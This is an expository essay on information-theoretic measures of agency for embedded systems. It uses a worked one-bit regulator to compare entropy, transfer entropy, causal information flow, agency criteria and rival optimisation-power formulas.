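# Measuring the agency of embedded systems with information theory

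## Embedded observers and the quantities used to measure them

An embedded observer is a physical part of a world that gathers information about that world and may act on it. Examples include a bacterium that swims towards sugar, a thermostat and a person. Each is made of the same sort of matter as its surroundings and follows the same laws, and those laws don't specify where it ends, what it senses or which of its changes count as actions. Measuring the agency of such a system means quantifying how far it behaves as an agent rather than drifting with its surroundings. Many of the proposed measures come from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to describe communication over noisy lines. Its unit, the bit, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so the same formula applies to a cell, a circuit and a pattern in a simulation.

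### Agents outside and inside their world

The usual theory of rational action assumes an agent that receives observations through one fixed channel and acts through another, and it identifies the actions that bring the best results. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic and give the example of Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. The best-known formal agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it reasons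 about.

Emmy, the embedded agent, is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. The lack of well-defined channels is the biggest problem for measurement. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a world much larger than Emmy may contain a second Emmy with the same program and the same past, and whether her decision then controls one body or two depends on where one draws the boundary around her. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contains a related formal construction, in which fixing the policies of some agents in a multi-agent environment produces another environment with fewer agents. The same robot can therefore be described either as an agent or as part of the environment.

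In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) treat an embedded observer's record as part of the observer's own physical state. They describe what the observer learns as a correlation that a physical interaction creates between this record and an object. On this view, the observer's information about the world is itself a fact about the world, which makes it measurable from outside. Such observers face limits on what they can learn even in a deterministic world.

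### A world without labels

The complete record of a simulated world may contain thousands of variables, their values at every time step, and the rule that produces each step from the last, without labelling any variable as a "sensor", "action" or "goal". Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that the laws of physics are the same in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, yet the two volumes plainly differ, and what the difference is remains an open question. He looked for agents in multivariate Markov chains, which are sets of variables whose next values depend, possibly with some randomness, on their present ones, and found no accepted formal way to pick out any entities in them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test for whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational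 agent with beliefs and goals, but notes that one may first have to explain how to pick out a candidate system from a causally closed universe.

Many definitions of an observer leave out how to choose its boundary. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) defines a minimal observer by its internal states, its inputs, its outputs, a rule for updating the states, a rule for producing the outputs, and a boundary between inside and outside. A thermostat fits this definition. It takes in "cold" or "hot", switches its internal state on or off, and turns a heater on or off, and its casing is the boundary. But a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one local rule, has no casings, so somebody has to designate a block of cells as the observer before the definition can be applied. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for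 Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) explicitly treats the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon as parts of the experimental specification, which nobody can infer just by calling some region an agent.

### The one-bit regulator

A very small system can illustrate the problem and every quantity below. At each time step, a disturbance $D$ takes the value 0 or 1 with equal chance. A sensor $S$ copies $D$ but gets it wrong one time in ten. The action $A$ equals $S$. The result is $X = D \oplus A$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or, "xor") gives 0 when two bits agree and 1 when they differ. The system does well when its action cancels the disturbance, so that $X = 0$. Touchette and Lloyd work out the same example, with different letters and a general error rate, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Since $D$ and $S$ determine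 $A$ and $X$, only four combinations of the variables' values occur.

| $D$ | $S$ | $A$ | $X$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

Without its column headings, the table describes an unlabelled world. The second and third columns are identical, so they don't distinguish sensing from acting. Worse, each of $D$, $A$ and $X$ is the xor of the other two, so the rows don't establish that $X$ results from $D$ and $A$. $X$ could instead be an independent source of noise, and $A$ could be $D$ corrupted by that noise. That world has no regulator, but it produces the same four rows with the same probabilities.

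### Entropy, information and channels

The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits that an optimal code needs per draw from it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The regulator's result $X$ equals 1 only when the sensor errs, so its entropy is $0.1 \times 3.322 + 0.9 \times 0.152 = 0.469$ bits. If the system had acted at random, $X$ would be distributed like a fair coin flip, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

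Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another: $I(D;S) = H(D) - H(D \mid S)$, where the second term is the entropy that remains in $D$ once one knows $S$. Before reading the sensor, $D$ is a fair coin. After reading it, $D$ agrees with the reading nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits. So

$$I(D;S) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

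An error rate of 10% removes nearly half the bit because the errors are unmarked, so anyone using the sensor has to doubt every reading a little.

The sensor gathers 0.531 bits, which equals the fall in the entropy of the result, from 1 bit to 0.469. Touchette and Lloyd prove in their earlier letter, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, that each bit a controller gathers can lower the entropy of the controlled system by at most one bit more than the best control without sensing could. Here, an action chosen without sensing either leaves the disturbance alone or flips it, and neither lowers the entropy of a fair bit. The regulator can therefore lower the entropy by at most 0.531 bits, which is the reduction it achieves.

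Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. As Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, explains it, this is the number of extra bits one spends by coding for a distribution $q$ when the true one is $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.531 bits when $p$ is the regulator's results (0.9 and 0.1) and $q$ is random action (0.5 and 0.5). Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.737 bits, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the divergence of two variables' joint distribution from the one that would hold if they were independent.

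Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$, is the information $Y$ gives about $X$ to someone who already knows $Z$. Conditioning can lower or raise the information two variables share. $D$ and $A$ share 0.531 bits, but none given $S$, because $A$ only copies $S$. $D$ and $X$ share no information, because the sensor is wrong equally often for both values of $D$, but anyone who knows both $A$ and $X$ can work out $D$ exactly, so $I(D;X \mid A) = 0.469$ bits.

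Transfer entropy brings in time. Schreiber devised it because mutual information is symmetric and also counts correlations that two processes owe to a shared history or a common input. In its simplest form it is the conditional mutual information

$$T_{Y \to X} = I(X_{n+1}; Y_n \mid X_n),$$

the help that $Y$'s present gives in predicting $X$'s next value beyond what $X$'s own present gives. If $Y$ is a string of fair coin tosses and $X$ repeats each toss one step later, the transfer is 1 bit from $Y$ to $X$ and 0 bits back. Schreiber's own test was a chain of coupled chaotic maps in which influence runs one way only. At one coupling strength the chain settles into a pattern that repeats every second step, and neighbouring sites then share 1 bit of mutual information while the transfer entropy is zero. Each site's past already fixes its future, so the neighbour has nothing to add.

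The last of the basic quantities describes a channel, meaning the table of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ that an input $x$ comes out as $y$. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution can produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The regulator's sensor has a capacity of 0.531 bits, and it delivers all of them when the disturbance $D$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If $D$ were 1 only one time in ten, the same sensor would deliver 0.211 bits. Capacity depends only on the sensor, while mutual information also depends on the distribution of $D$. A measure of agency can therefore be based on what a system could do, using capacity, or on what it does, using mutual information.

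### Watching and intervening

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish how much knowing a source's state helps predict a variable from how much changing the source would change the variable. The literature had conflated the two. Although transfer entropy is described as directional, it measures predictive value rather than causal effect, because it is still a correlation in observed data.

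The regulator's table is consistent with both a world in which $A$ acts on $X$ and a world in which $X$ is noise that corrupts $A$. We can distinguish them by holding $D$ at 0 and forcing $A$ to be 1. This makes $X$ become 1 in the first world but does not affect $X$ in the second.

Two variables can be correlated even though neither influences the other. If a lamp beside the regulator lights whenever $D = 1$, the lamp and the action share 0.531 bits, as many as the disturbance and the action do, but switching the lamp by hand doesn't change the action. Influence without correlation gets less attention, and it also occurs in the regulator. $A$ is one of only two variables that determine $X$, but $X$ is 0 nine times in ten whether $A$ is 0 or 1, so $I(A;X) = 0$. This quantity would also be zero for a system that acted at random. In Touchette and Lloyd's analysis, zero is even a good sign when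 every action changes the entropy by the same amount, because a controller that acts on what it senses then makes full use of its information if and only if it shares no information with the result.

When describing an intervention, we must still specify what else stays fixed. LuValle and colleagues toss a fair coin $U$ to decide whether to flip a chosen variable, then compute the mutual information between $U$ and some later response. They warn that this mutual information is zero if the response is $U$ xor an independent fair noise bit, even though the flip always changes the response for any given value of the noise. In the regulator, the disturbance $D$ acts as the noise. If the coin sets $A$ while $D$ varies freely, the coin and the result share 0 bits, but they share 1 bit if $D$ is held fixed.

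Ay and Polani's information flow, the causal measure that Lizier and Prokopenko adopt, builds the fixing into the definition. It is mutual information with imposed values, written $do(\cdot)$, in place of observed ones. For the direct effect of $A$ on $X$ it reads

$$I(A \to X \mid do(D)) = \sum_{d,a,x} p(d)\,p(a \mid do(d))\,p(x \mid do(a,d)) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid do(a,d))}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(d))\,p(x \mid do(a',d))}.$$

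The regulator scores 0.469 bits. In the formula, $A$ varies only as much as it would under the imposed disturbance, and with $D$ fixed, the action varies only because of the sensor's mistakes. A perfect sensor would therefore reduce the flow to zero, even though the regulator would be perfect. That seems to me a poor way to measure regulation, and a reason to check which distribution of actions a causal measure assumes before trusting it.

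The two kinds of measure also give different results in larger systems. Lizier and Prokopenko compared them on rule 54, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a row is 0 or 1 and updates from its own state and those of its two neighbours. For influence one cell to the right, transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after also conditioning on the other neighbour, compared with 0.523 bits for information flow. The values differ because, in the automaton's repeating background, a cell's past almost completely predicts its future, so its neighbour transfers almost no information to it, even though changing the neighbour would change the cell. Gliders, the patterns that travel across the background, stand out sharply in transfer entropy but hardly at all in information flow. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend using information flow first to find the causes, then transfer entropy to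 follow the signals.

Often nobody can intervene, and then the causal numbers have to come from records. One method, the back-door adjustment, takes a set of variables $U$ that blocks every path by which a common cause could reach both source and target, and averages over it:

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_u p(y \mid x,u)\,p(u).$$

It works only if every relevant combination of values appears in the data. The regulator's data meet this condition because its faulty sensor makes it act wrongly on one step in ten. With a perfect sensor, the combination $D = 0$, $A = 1$ would never occur, and the data would contain no evidence of what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same failure in an agent reasoning about its own actions. If the agent is certain that it will not take some action, it gives that action probability zero, and computing the action's expected result by conditioning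 gives 0/0.

Even information quantities measured with a full set of experiments don't show whether a regulator succeeds. If the regulator is rewired so that $A$ is the opposite of $S$, the sensor still gathers 0.531 bits, $X$ still has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and every interventional number above stays the same, but the system now fails nine times in ten. LuValle and colleagues make this point more generally for a binary regulation task. They show that successful regulation requires a positive minimum amount of causal information, but they also construct controllers with identical information profiles and opposite outcomes.

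Measuring agency therefore begins with the requirements for a measure, including whether the rewired regulator should score as high as the original. The second step is to define the system's boundary, because every quantity above depends on which variables belong to the system. The third step is to choose a measure. Its raw value needs correcting where several variables carry the same information, or where the system lacks the computing power to use the information it carries. The last steps are to estimate the corrected value from finite data and to check the method on systems whose answer one can work out by hand, such as the one-bit regulator.

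## What a measure of agency must do, and where the demands conflict

The rewired regulator nearly always fails, and whether it should still score as high as the original depends on the purpose of the score. Equal scores are fine if the measure is meant to show how strongly a system's behaviour depends on its surroundings, but useless if it is meant to show how well the system pursues a goal. Whoever builds a measure of goal pursuit must also decide whose goal counts, since nothing inside the regulator makes $X = 0$ better than $X = 1$. The literature makes at least eight such demands of a measure, often only in passing, and some of them conflict.

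### Eight requirements

A measure shouldn't need anyone to label the agent first, since the record of a world contains no labels. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue in *Defining Agency* that relying on an observer to separate a system from its surroundings also leads to an infinite regress, because the observer is an agent too and needs another observer to separate it from its own surroundings.

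The score should come in degrees, because regulation does not suddenly stop at any point as the error rate of the regulator's sensor rises from 1% to 49%. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a system can meet its norms more or less adequately, and *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) places systems on a spectrum from mere pattern formation to self-maintenance guided from within.

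A measure of agency should track causes, for the reasons that Lizier and Prokopenko's comparison made clear. Barandiaran and colleagues give a good example of what correlations miss: one person dives off a cliff into the sea and another falls off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, and the two events differ physically only in the split second before the feet leave the rock. Statistical measures of influence would probably miss that difference without a large sample of nearly identical jumps. They also typically assume stationary data and weak non-linearity.

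A measure of agency should rank the clear cases correctly. Hardly anyone thinks a flame is more of an agent than a cell, though people disagree about thermostats. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so a measure that rewards persistence alone can't distinguish them.

The score should depend only on what crosses the system's boundary. If we replace the wire between the regulator's sensor and its action with two inverters in a row, nothing changes outside the system, and the score shouldn't change either. This is a strong form of the common idea that a system's material is irrelevant. Kagan, Baccetti and colleagues (2026) adopt the weaker form in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* and look for a test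 that works equally on machine-learning models, electronic devices and cultures of neurons.

A measure of agency should give the same result when the system is redescribed, or else the measurer should state the frame they chose, meaning the variables, boundary, time step, time horizon and baseline. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because agency then could not be an objective feature of a system. There is a real danger of mistaking the observer's frame for a feature of the system. As Horibe and Suzuki note, an observer can describe even a simple feedback device as performing Bayesian inference, using a model of the world that the observer supplied and the device does not contain. They therefore distinguish the large-scale variables that a system's own dynamics generate from those that an observer computes by averaging over details.

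A measure of agency shouldn't increase when a system copies information it already has. In the regulator, $S$ and $A$ each share 0.531 bits with the disturbance, but these are the same 0.531 bits stored twice. Adding the two gives 1.062 bits, which is more than the disturbance contains.

Finally, the measure should be computable with limited resources. A world of only 50 binary variables has more than $10^{15}$ joint states, and some clean definitions, like that of AIXI, can't be computed at all.

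### Conditions for being an agent at all

Barandiaran and colleagues judge the clear cases by three conditions. Individuality requires the system itself, rather than an observer, to distinguish it from its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with them. Normativity requires it to regulate that interaction by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient for minimal agency, and they apply them to five cases.

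| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

To match the verdicts in the table, a numerical measure has to fall to zero when any of the three scores is zero, as their product or minimum does. A sum would instead give the tremor two thirds of the bacterium's total.

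The condition of asymmetry is the closest to a formula. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider defining the source of an action by who supplies the energy, which fails for a bird gliding on the wind, and then by statistical influence, which fails for the diver. They settle on modulation. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $E$ the state of the environment and $Q$ the set of conditions under which the two interact:

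$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

The first two equations are symmetrical. The third breaks the symmetry, because for some interval $T$ the system changes one of the conditions, $p$, and the environment typically doesn't. The diver's muscles change $p$ from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then produces the rest of the dive. The same muscle movements in the middle of a field would only produce a hop, so an action also depends on the conditions in $Q$ that the diver doesn't control.

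Their full definition identifies an agent by its organisation, as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network also changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes. A living cell qualifies, but the processes could also be patterns of neural activity or social habits rather than chemical reactions. The one-bit regulator doesn't qualify, since no part of it keeps any other part going, and its norm comes from whoever decided that $X = 0$ is success. On this account the original regulator and the rewired one are equally far from agency, because rewiring only changes how well the regulator meets a norm set by someone else.

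All this conflicts with the requirement that only what crosses the boundary should matter. Barandiaran and colleagues say that we have to look inside a system to learn whether its norm is its own, and that attributions based on behaviour alone are much weaker. A tremor and a deliberate shake, for example, can move a hand along the same path. Kagan and colleagues make a similar argument using poker, where the best player may lose through bad luck but would have won with other cards. This case is easier, because a measure that uses only what crosses the boundary can still include what the player would do with every possible hand. But no set of hands would distinguish a player who reasons from one who follows a complete table of prepared moves. Anyone who thinks that this difference matters to agency has to give up the boundary requirement.

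The hierarchy of Kagan and colleagues is a 2026 attempt to look inside with modest tools. They don't define agency. They propose a condition that a system must meet to be a candidate, based on how its handling of input $I$ to produce output $R$ changes over time, with $\varepsilon$ for noise. A Class I system only scales its input:

$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\,I(t) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where the gain $\alpha$ may drift but never depends on the input. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation $\mathcal{T}$, which may involve memory: $R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$. In a Class III system the transformation itself changes with the system's own output, by some rule $\mathcal{G}$:

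$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t).$$

Under this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, and many Class III systems are not agents. The one-bit regulator is in Class I because its action is the disturbance plus noise.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class and plotted its output against a sine-wave input. The Class I device, a switch that they call a thermostat, traced two straight lines. The Class II device, a memristor, is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. It traced a closed loop, the usual sign of memory. For Class III, they added slow feedback that adjusts the memristor's input gain and bias to its recent activity, and the loop drifted. They also swept the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and fitted a straight line to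 each window of about four seconds. The plain memristor's fitted gain settled to a constant, while the adaptive one's rose with frequency.

The tests are easy to run and need no labelled goals, but the classes are less clear-cut than the plots make them look. The adaptive memristor's gain and bias follow fixed equations, so if we count them as part of its internal state, the whole device obeys one unchanging law and belongs in Class II. The class therefore depends on which quantities the measurer calls "state" and which "rule", a choice of frame that Kagan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their thermostat examples have the same ambiguity, since they place an on/off thermostat in Class I and a "bang-bang" thermostat, which is also an on/off controller, in Class II. Barandiaran and colleagues face a similar question about $p$ and admit that what counts as modulating a parameter is a potential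 problem for their equations.

López-Díaz and Gershenson set a higher threshold for biological agency. They take a formal model of an organisation that builds itself, with one part for fabrication and one for assembly, and delete specified relations to see what remains. They use the weakened versions to distinguish four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates, from within, the constraints that hold it together. It is goal-directed if its maintenance is biased towards staying viable. It becomes an agent when it also changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures, and it is open-ended if it can also rebuild the variables and norms that define its future viability.

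Horibe and Suzuki describe a bacterium that seems to anticipate in this way. *E. coli* suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, before oxygen falls, and populations can evolve to weaken this response when the correlation between temperature and oxygen reverses. The one-bit regulator does not anticipate, because it responds only to a disturbance that has already occurred.

López-Díaz and Gershenson group *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran and colleagues, with accounts that equate agency with robust goal-directedness, and object that such accounts are too permissive. The objection is only partly fair, because Barandiaran and colleagues already exclude norms that an observer imposes. The main disagreement is over anticipation, which their definition doesn't require.

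The four conditions form only a partial order, so some pairs of organisations can't be ranked because each retains a relation that the other lacks. Since a single number would rank every pair, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a profile of several experimental signatures instead. If they are right, some comparisons based on a single agency score have no basis in the systems.

### Demands written as axioms

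Most of these requirements are too loose to contradict each other formally. In 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel made them precise for optimisation power, which is how far a system moves outcomes up a preference ordering compared with a baseline. They hoped to do for optimisation what Shannon did for information. Their *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviewed earlier proposals, and they then wrote down what a good measure should satisfy.

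Their setting has a finite set of outcomes, a default distribution $p$ over them, the distribution $q$ that results from some action, and a utility function $u$ that gives each outcome a number. Write $E_q[u]$ for the average utility under $q$. The measure $OP(p,q,u)$ should have six formal properties:

1. Continuity: small changes in $p$, $q$ or $u$ produce small changes in $OP$.
2. Invariance under scaling: $OP(p,q,\alpha u) = OP(p,q,u)$ for every $\alpha > 0$.
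3. Invariance under translation: $OP(p,q,u+\beta) = OP(p,q,u)$ for every $\beta$.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: $OP(p,q,u) = 0$ whenever $E_q[u] = E_p[u]$.
5. Strict monotonicity: if $E_q[u] > E_r[u]$, then $OP(p,q,u) > OP(p,r,u)$.
6. Convex-linearity: $OP(p,\lambda q + (1-\lambda) r,u) = \lambda\, OP(p,q,u) + (1-\lambda)\, OP(p,r,u)$ for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

The two invariances apply the redescription requirement to utilities, which have no natural unit or zero. Multiplying them all by 3 or adding 10 to each describes the same preferences among gambles. Convex-linearity comes from the analogy with Shannon. It holds exactly when each single outcome has its own score and the score of a distribution is the average of those scores, just as entropy is the average information content of single outcomes. The seventh demand is an informal one, that the measure be interesting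 and not weird. It should lead to insights that expected utility alone wouldn't easily yield, and it shouldn't change wildly when someone adds an impossible outcome to the list.

The six formal properties leave almost no room for the seventh. By convex-linearity, $OP$ is an average under $q$ of some score $v(x)$ for each outcome $x$, where $v$ may depend on $p$ and $u$. A function that gives each outcome a number is a utility function, so $v$ is one. By strict monotonicity, $v$ ranks all distributions in the same order as $u$ does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two utility functions with this property differ only in unit and zero, so $v = cu + b$ with $c$ positive. The requirement of zero for unchanged expected utility then fixes $b$, because the average of $v$ under $p$ must be 0. What remains is

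$$OP(p,q,u) = c\,\big(E_q[u] - E_p[u]\big),$$

where $c$ may depend on $p$ and $u$, and must shrink by a factor of $\alpha$ when $u$ grows by $\alpha$, to satisfy the invariances. Conversely, any such formula has all six properties if $c$ varies continuously. So the measure is the gain in expected utility, in some choice of units.

$OP$ cannot be continuous at the indifferent utility function, which rates all outcomes equally, and the list omits this exception. Because $OP$ is invariant under scaling, shrinking any $u$ towards the indifferent function leaves $OP$ unchanged. If $OP$ were continuous there, it would have the same value for every $u$, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Excluding the indifferent function removes the contradiction.

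Only $c$ remains to be chosen. Dividing by the gap between the best and the worst utility gives the regulator a score of 0.4, since it raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of utility under the default gives 0.8, an effect size that a statistician might report. This number is sensible, but it isn't in bits and is unrelated to how much information the regulator uses. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel treat the result as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure that satisfies the six axioms, but leave open that a subtler $c$ might provide one.

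### What the rival formulas give up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposal started this line of work, used only an ordering of outcomes. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative logarithm. The second best of eight outcomes scores $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits. With a default distribution in place of counting, and an average over what the action produces, this becomes

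$$OP_Y(p,q,u) = -\sum_x q(x)\log_2 \sum_{y:\,u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y).$$

A score of two bits now means that the default had a one-in-four chance of performing this well. For the regulator, with random action as the default, success scores 1 bit and failure scores 0, so the average is 0.9 bits.

$OP_Y$ has both invariances and convex-linearity, but lacks the other three properties. Take three outcomes with utilities $u = (0,3,4)$ and default $p = (1/3,1/3,1/3)$. An action that makes the middle outcome certain has an expected utility of 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores $-\log_2(2/3) = 0.585$ bits. An even mix of the worst and best outcomes has a lower expected utility of 2, but scores $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1.585) = 0.792$ bits. The default scores 0.723 bits, so securing the middle outcome scores lower than doing nothing, even though it raises expected utility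 from 2.33 to 3. $OP_Y$ is also discontinuous. If the utility of the middle outcome rises to 4, the score of the best outcome drops from 1.585 to 0.585 bits as soon as the two tie.

The counterexample is less damaging if all we have is an ordering. The utilities $(0,1,4)$ put the outcomes in the same order as $(0,3,4)$, but they make the sure middle outcome worth 1 and the mix worth 2, so Yudkowsky's ranking is right. No measure that uses only the order can be right in both cases. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes this to reflect a real difference between optimisation and agency. On this view, optimisation is a state moving up an ordering, which requires no utilities, but an agent needs utilities because it has to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a small improvement and a 60% chance of a large one, each with its own risk of a loss.

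Garrabrant's proposal keeps the utilities and gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of disturbance that ignores goals, for which he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default. The score of an improvement is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good:

$$OP_G^{+}(p,q,u) = \min_{q' :\, E_{q'}[u] \ge E_q[u]} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q').$$

Disturbance beyond this minimum adds nothing to the score. If expected utility has fallen, $OP_G^{+}$ is zero, and the measure subtracts the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to at least its default level, $\min D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q')$ over all $q'$ with $E_{q'}[u] \ge E_p[u]$. In the three-outcome example, the least disturbing way to reach a utility of 3 is the distribution $(1/6, 1/3, 1/2)$, which scores 0.138 bits. The mix of extremes has lower expected utility than the default and scores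 $-0.020$, so both scores have the right sign.

| | Yudkowsky (bits) | Garrabrant (bits) | Utility gain as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 0.9 | 0.737 | 0.4 |
| Rewired regulator | 0.1 | −0.531 | −0.4 |
| Random action | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 0.585 | 0.138 | 0.167 |
| Even mix of extremes | 0.792 | −0.020 | −0.083 |

Garrabrant's measure cleanly separates the two regulators, which none of the quantities of information did. But although the regulator and the rewired regulator change expected utility by the same amount in opposite directions, their scores differ in size. This is because the measure treats a decline in expected utility as collateral damage and scores it by how much it would take to repair. If we instead treat the decline as deliberate and measure the disturbance needed to do as badly, the rewired regulator scores $-0.737$.

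A bigger problem is that the score has no upper limit. It is 2.33 bits when the sensor errs one time in a hundred, 3.98 bits when it errs one time in a thousand, and infinite when the sensor is perfect, because $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q')$ is infinite when $q'$ gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under $p$. Yudkowsky's measure gives the perfect regulator 1 bit, the size of the disturbance. The loss of convex-linearity also means that the divergence score is not an average of scores for single outcomes, so it is analogous to entropy but has no counterpart to information content.

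Other repairs failed sooner. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries weighting Yudkowsky's sum by how far each outcome's utility exceeds that of the worst one. The regulator then always scores 0, because the worse of its two outcomes contributes nothing to the sum and the other contributes all of it. Adding a third outcome that never happens and has a utility of $-1000$ raises the score to 0.899 bits. The post says such additions should push the score towards zero, but the formula as stated pushes it towards Yudkowsky's score.

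The same post reviews John Wentworth's translation of utility into code lengths, which makes maximising expected utility equivalent to minimising a number of bits. But those bits are the original utilities in another form, so doubling $u$ doubles them. Alex Altair tentatively suggested dividing the rate of change of expected utility by the size of expected utility. Applied to the regulator's whole gain, this gives 0.8 if success is worth 1 and failure 0, but 0.038 if 10 is added to both values.

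MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think that sequences of events are the most promising direction. Shannon required the information in two independent events to add up, and a measure of optimisation might do the same. Neither leading formula does so in the obvious test, where two independent regulators run and utility is the number of successes. Yudkowsky's formula gives the pair 1.69 bits rather than the sum of 1.8, and Garrabrant's gives 1.25 rather than 1.47, because an average of 1.8 successes can be reached with less disturbance than two separate regulators cause.

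Some readers of the axioms doubted that expected utility should determine the score. One imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives the robbery less optimisation power, even though the robbery is much harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation, and that a desirable result is some evidence of a wide range of options. Strict monotonicity and the axiom that assigns zero when expected utility is unchanged make the score measure benefit rather than difficulty, and a measure of how much a system can do would have to drop both.

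### The baseline and the agent it leaves out

Every formula in this family compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and someone has to specify that baseline. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The baseline might be a friend who turns at random at every junction, but nobody expects the friend to drive that way. A realistic forecast has the car reaching the airport whichever way it turns, because the forecaster knows the driver is capable.

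Abram Demski objected in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that building the baseline means forgetting the agent while keeping everything else one knows about the world. He added that any general procedure for this would probably need an "agency detector" to identify what to delete. A measure that depends on the agent already being identified can't be used to find it, so it fails the requirement of working without a labelled agent.

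The one-bit regulator supports his claim, because the same data can give a score of 0.737 bits or 0, depending on where the agent is. We got 0.737 bits by replacing the column $A$ with a coin toss and recomputing $X = D \oplus A$. But the regulator's table also fits a world where $X$ is independent noise. In that world, $X$ is still 0 nine times in ten after we replace $A$, so Garrabrant's score is 0.

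Knowing where the agent is doesn't settle which baseline to use, either. Suppose the disturbance is 1 only one time in ten, and the sensor still errs at its usual rate. The regulator succeeds nine times in ten, as before. Compared with random action, it again scores 0.737 bits by Garrabrant's formula and 0.9 by Yudkowsky's. But if we remove the regulator and let the disturbance through, the outcome is still a success nine times in ten, so the regulator's contribution by Garrabrant's formula is zero. Random action is a suitable baseline for measuring how well the system chooses among its actions, and absence is the suitable one for measuring what difference its presence makes. The two baselines give the same result in the original example because the disturbance there is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

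One commenter replied to Demski that people delete agents from their picture of the world all the time, as when they compare a competent friend with a typical person, and get meaningful results. The commenter also suggested avoiding the deletion by comparing the observed trajectory with the average over every trajectory the whole system could follow. That average would include the optimiser, but so many other trajectories would dilute its effect that it would hardly matter. Demski accepted that people can make such deletions but doubted that any satisfying mathematical version exists without a detector hidden inside. The commenter had credited the averaging to Alex Flint's framework, and Demski disagreed with that too. He read Flint as looking for states that a whole system tends to return to after a disturbance, which needs no baseline. Averaging does need one, because someone must decide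 how much weight to give each possible trajectory.

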